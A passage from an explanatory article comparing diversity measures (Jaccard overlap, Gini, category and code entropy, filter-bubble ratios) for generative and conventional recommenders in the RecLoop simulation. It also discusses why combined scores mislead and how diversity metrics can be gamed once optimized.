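TIGER had the least overlap between shoppers but the highest Gini. The two measures rank the models differently because they are sensitive to different parts of the catalogue. Using the identity between overlap and the Herfindahl index, and the limits on the Jaccard index, overlap converts to an effective number of products of about 180 to 360 for TIGER and 50 to 100 for SASRec. The Gini values are equivalent to about 360 products for TIGER and 1,100 for SASRec. SASRec apparently reached far more of the 11,924 toys but put a few hits into many lists. TIGER gave most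 of its exposure to a few hundred toys, none as dominant as SASRec's hits.

OneRec shows a different disagreement, between individual diversity and similarity between shoppers. Its category entropy, measured with the finest categories, rose to about 1.5 times its starting value and stayed there. The mean Jaccard index rose from 0.048 in the first round to 0.103 in the fourth, then fell to 0.057 by the last. In the fourth round, two random shoppers shared between 0.5 and 0.9 of their five products on average. Lists had become more varied and more alike, a small step from Case A towards Case B. A study would need to measure overlap throughout the rounds to see both the convergence and its reversal. Yang and colleagues suggest that early feedback drew many shoppers to the same region of the catalogue and that the model then spread them out again.

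The gain in variety depends on the category scheme. The finest scheme has 191 categories, and the next coarser one has 41. With 41 categories, OneRec's entropy ended below its starting value. Its lists may have moved into fewer broad categories but more kinds of product within each.

The paper also plots entropy only relative to each recommender's first round. A list of five products can have at most 2.32 bits of entropy, so if OneRec's average rose to 1.57 times its starting value, that average began at 1.48 bits or less. Another recommender could have lost entropy and still ended with more varied lists than OneRec.

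OneRec had lower coverage than the other three recommenders, meaning it recommended fewer different toys, but Yang and colleagues point out that a narrow set of products can still span many categories.

#### The code-level measure

Generative recommenders represent each product as a series of codes, from coarse to fine, and Yang and colleagues measured the entropy of the codes at each of three positions. For TIGER on office products, entropy fell by 53.6% at the first position, 40.4% at the second and 13.4% at the third. The ten most common first codes' share of recommendations rose from 27.0% to 86.6%. These results agree with the high Gini coefficient and also show where the narrowing happened. TIGER was choosing from fewer broad regions of the catalogue but kept more of its variety within them.

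For OneRec on toys and games, the entropy of the first codes fell from 0.957 to 0.844 of the maximum, while entropy over the finest shop categories rose. The codes are a classification that the system learned, and they need not match the shop's departments.

The paper defines code entropy as an average over individual lists. But a list of five products can use at most five of the 256 possible codes, so its entropy can't exceed 0.29 of the maximum. Values such as 0.957 must therefore come from pooled recommendations and describe collective diversity, which removes some of the apparent conflict with the rise in individual entropy. SASRec and Mamba4Rec have no such codes, so this measure can't be used to compare conventional recommenders with generative ones.

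#### What simulated shoppers can support

The shoppers in RecLoop can't search, leave or buy elsewhere, so the feedback loop is as strong as it can be. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate the shoppers' choices against real behaviour. They also ran each setting only once, so the spike in overlap could be due to chance. They treat the results as comparisons between recommenders under identical conditions and advise against taking the effect sizes as estimates for real platforms.

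Even those comparisons may depend on how the simulated users behave. In a test on film ratings, *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) found that changing the users' behaviour under one recommender altered diversity more than switching to another recommender did. Simulating a second set of shoppers with different habits would test RecLoop's ranking better than running more rounds with the same shoppers.

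### Why one combined score hides the disagreement

Suppose we rank the four recommenders on toys and games from best to worst by Jaccard index and by Gini coefficient, then add the ranks. TIGER comes first on Jaccard and fourth on Gini, and SASRec comes third and second, so both score 5 even though TIGER neglects most of the catalogue and SASRec repeats a few hits. A maker of obscure toys and a critic who fears that every child will get the same present have good reason to disagree about which is worse, so the combined score isn't enough for either of them.

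*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* gives three reasons not to merge scores, which also apply to diversity. The scores have different scales, some are averages over users while others come from pooled output, and the merged score has no clear meaning. In the toys and games data, the final Gini values differ by up to 0.21 and the Jaccard values by only 0.043, so a plain average would mostly reproduce the Gini ranking.

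The paper illustrates the problem with three models, of which A is the fairest, B is the most relevant and C is in between. A simple average ranks A first. The paper instead proposes working out the best fairness attainable at each level of relevance, choosing a balance between the two, and measuring each model's distance from that point. C is then closest, at 0.376. This is better because the target is explicit, but A and B get almost the same distance (0.582 and 0.578) despite having opposite weaknesses, so the separate scores are still needed.

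A ratio can mislead in the same way. Anwar and colleagues define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity (between users' averages) divided by intra-user diversity (within each user's consumption). If the two values are 4 and 2, the ratio is 2. It drops to 1 if users become more alike (2 and 2) or if each user's consumption broadens (4 and 4). In their simulation, recommenders based on past consumption mainly made users more alike, which lowered the ratio. Another recommender, which gave more prominence to niche items, raised both kinds of diversity but also raised the ratio, which counts as a stronger filter bubble under this definition. Interpreting the ratio requires both components, which Anwar and colleagues report.

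### When a measure becomes the target

A measure that works well for monitoring a system can stop working once engineers optimize it, because they may raise the score without reducing the harm. Intra-list distance, for example, favours near-copies at the extremes. When Ohsaka and Togashi chose points from an oval cloud to maximize it, they got points only from the two far ends. A news service that optimized it over political positions could therefore end up dropping every moderate article.

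Other measures have similar shortcuts. Rotating obscure items through one slot can raise coverage, and showing popular items less often can lower the average overlap between users. Even a real improvement in list diversity may not reduce the harm it was meant to address. In the simulation with Epinions data, re-ranking made lists more varied but left polarization almost unchanged.

A platform can keep some measures out of the optimization and use them to check whether gains in the target are real. If engineers optimize intra-list distance, the analyst can track the smallest distance between two items in each list, the similarity between users, and the results of a regular survey. If the target improves while these stay the same or get worse, the gain probably comes from how the target is calculated, not from more diverse recommendations.
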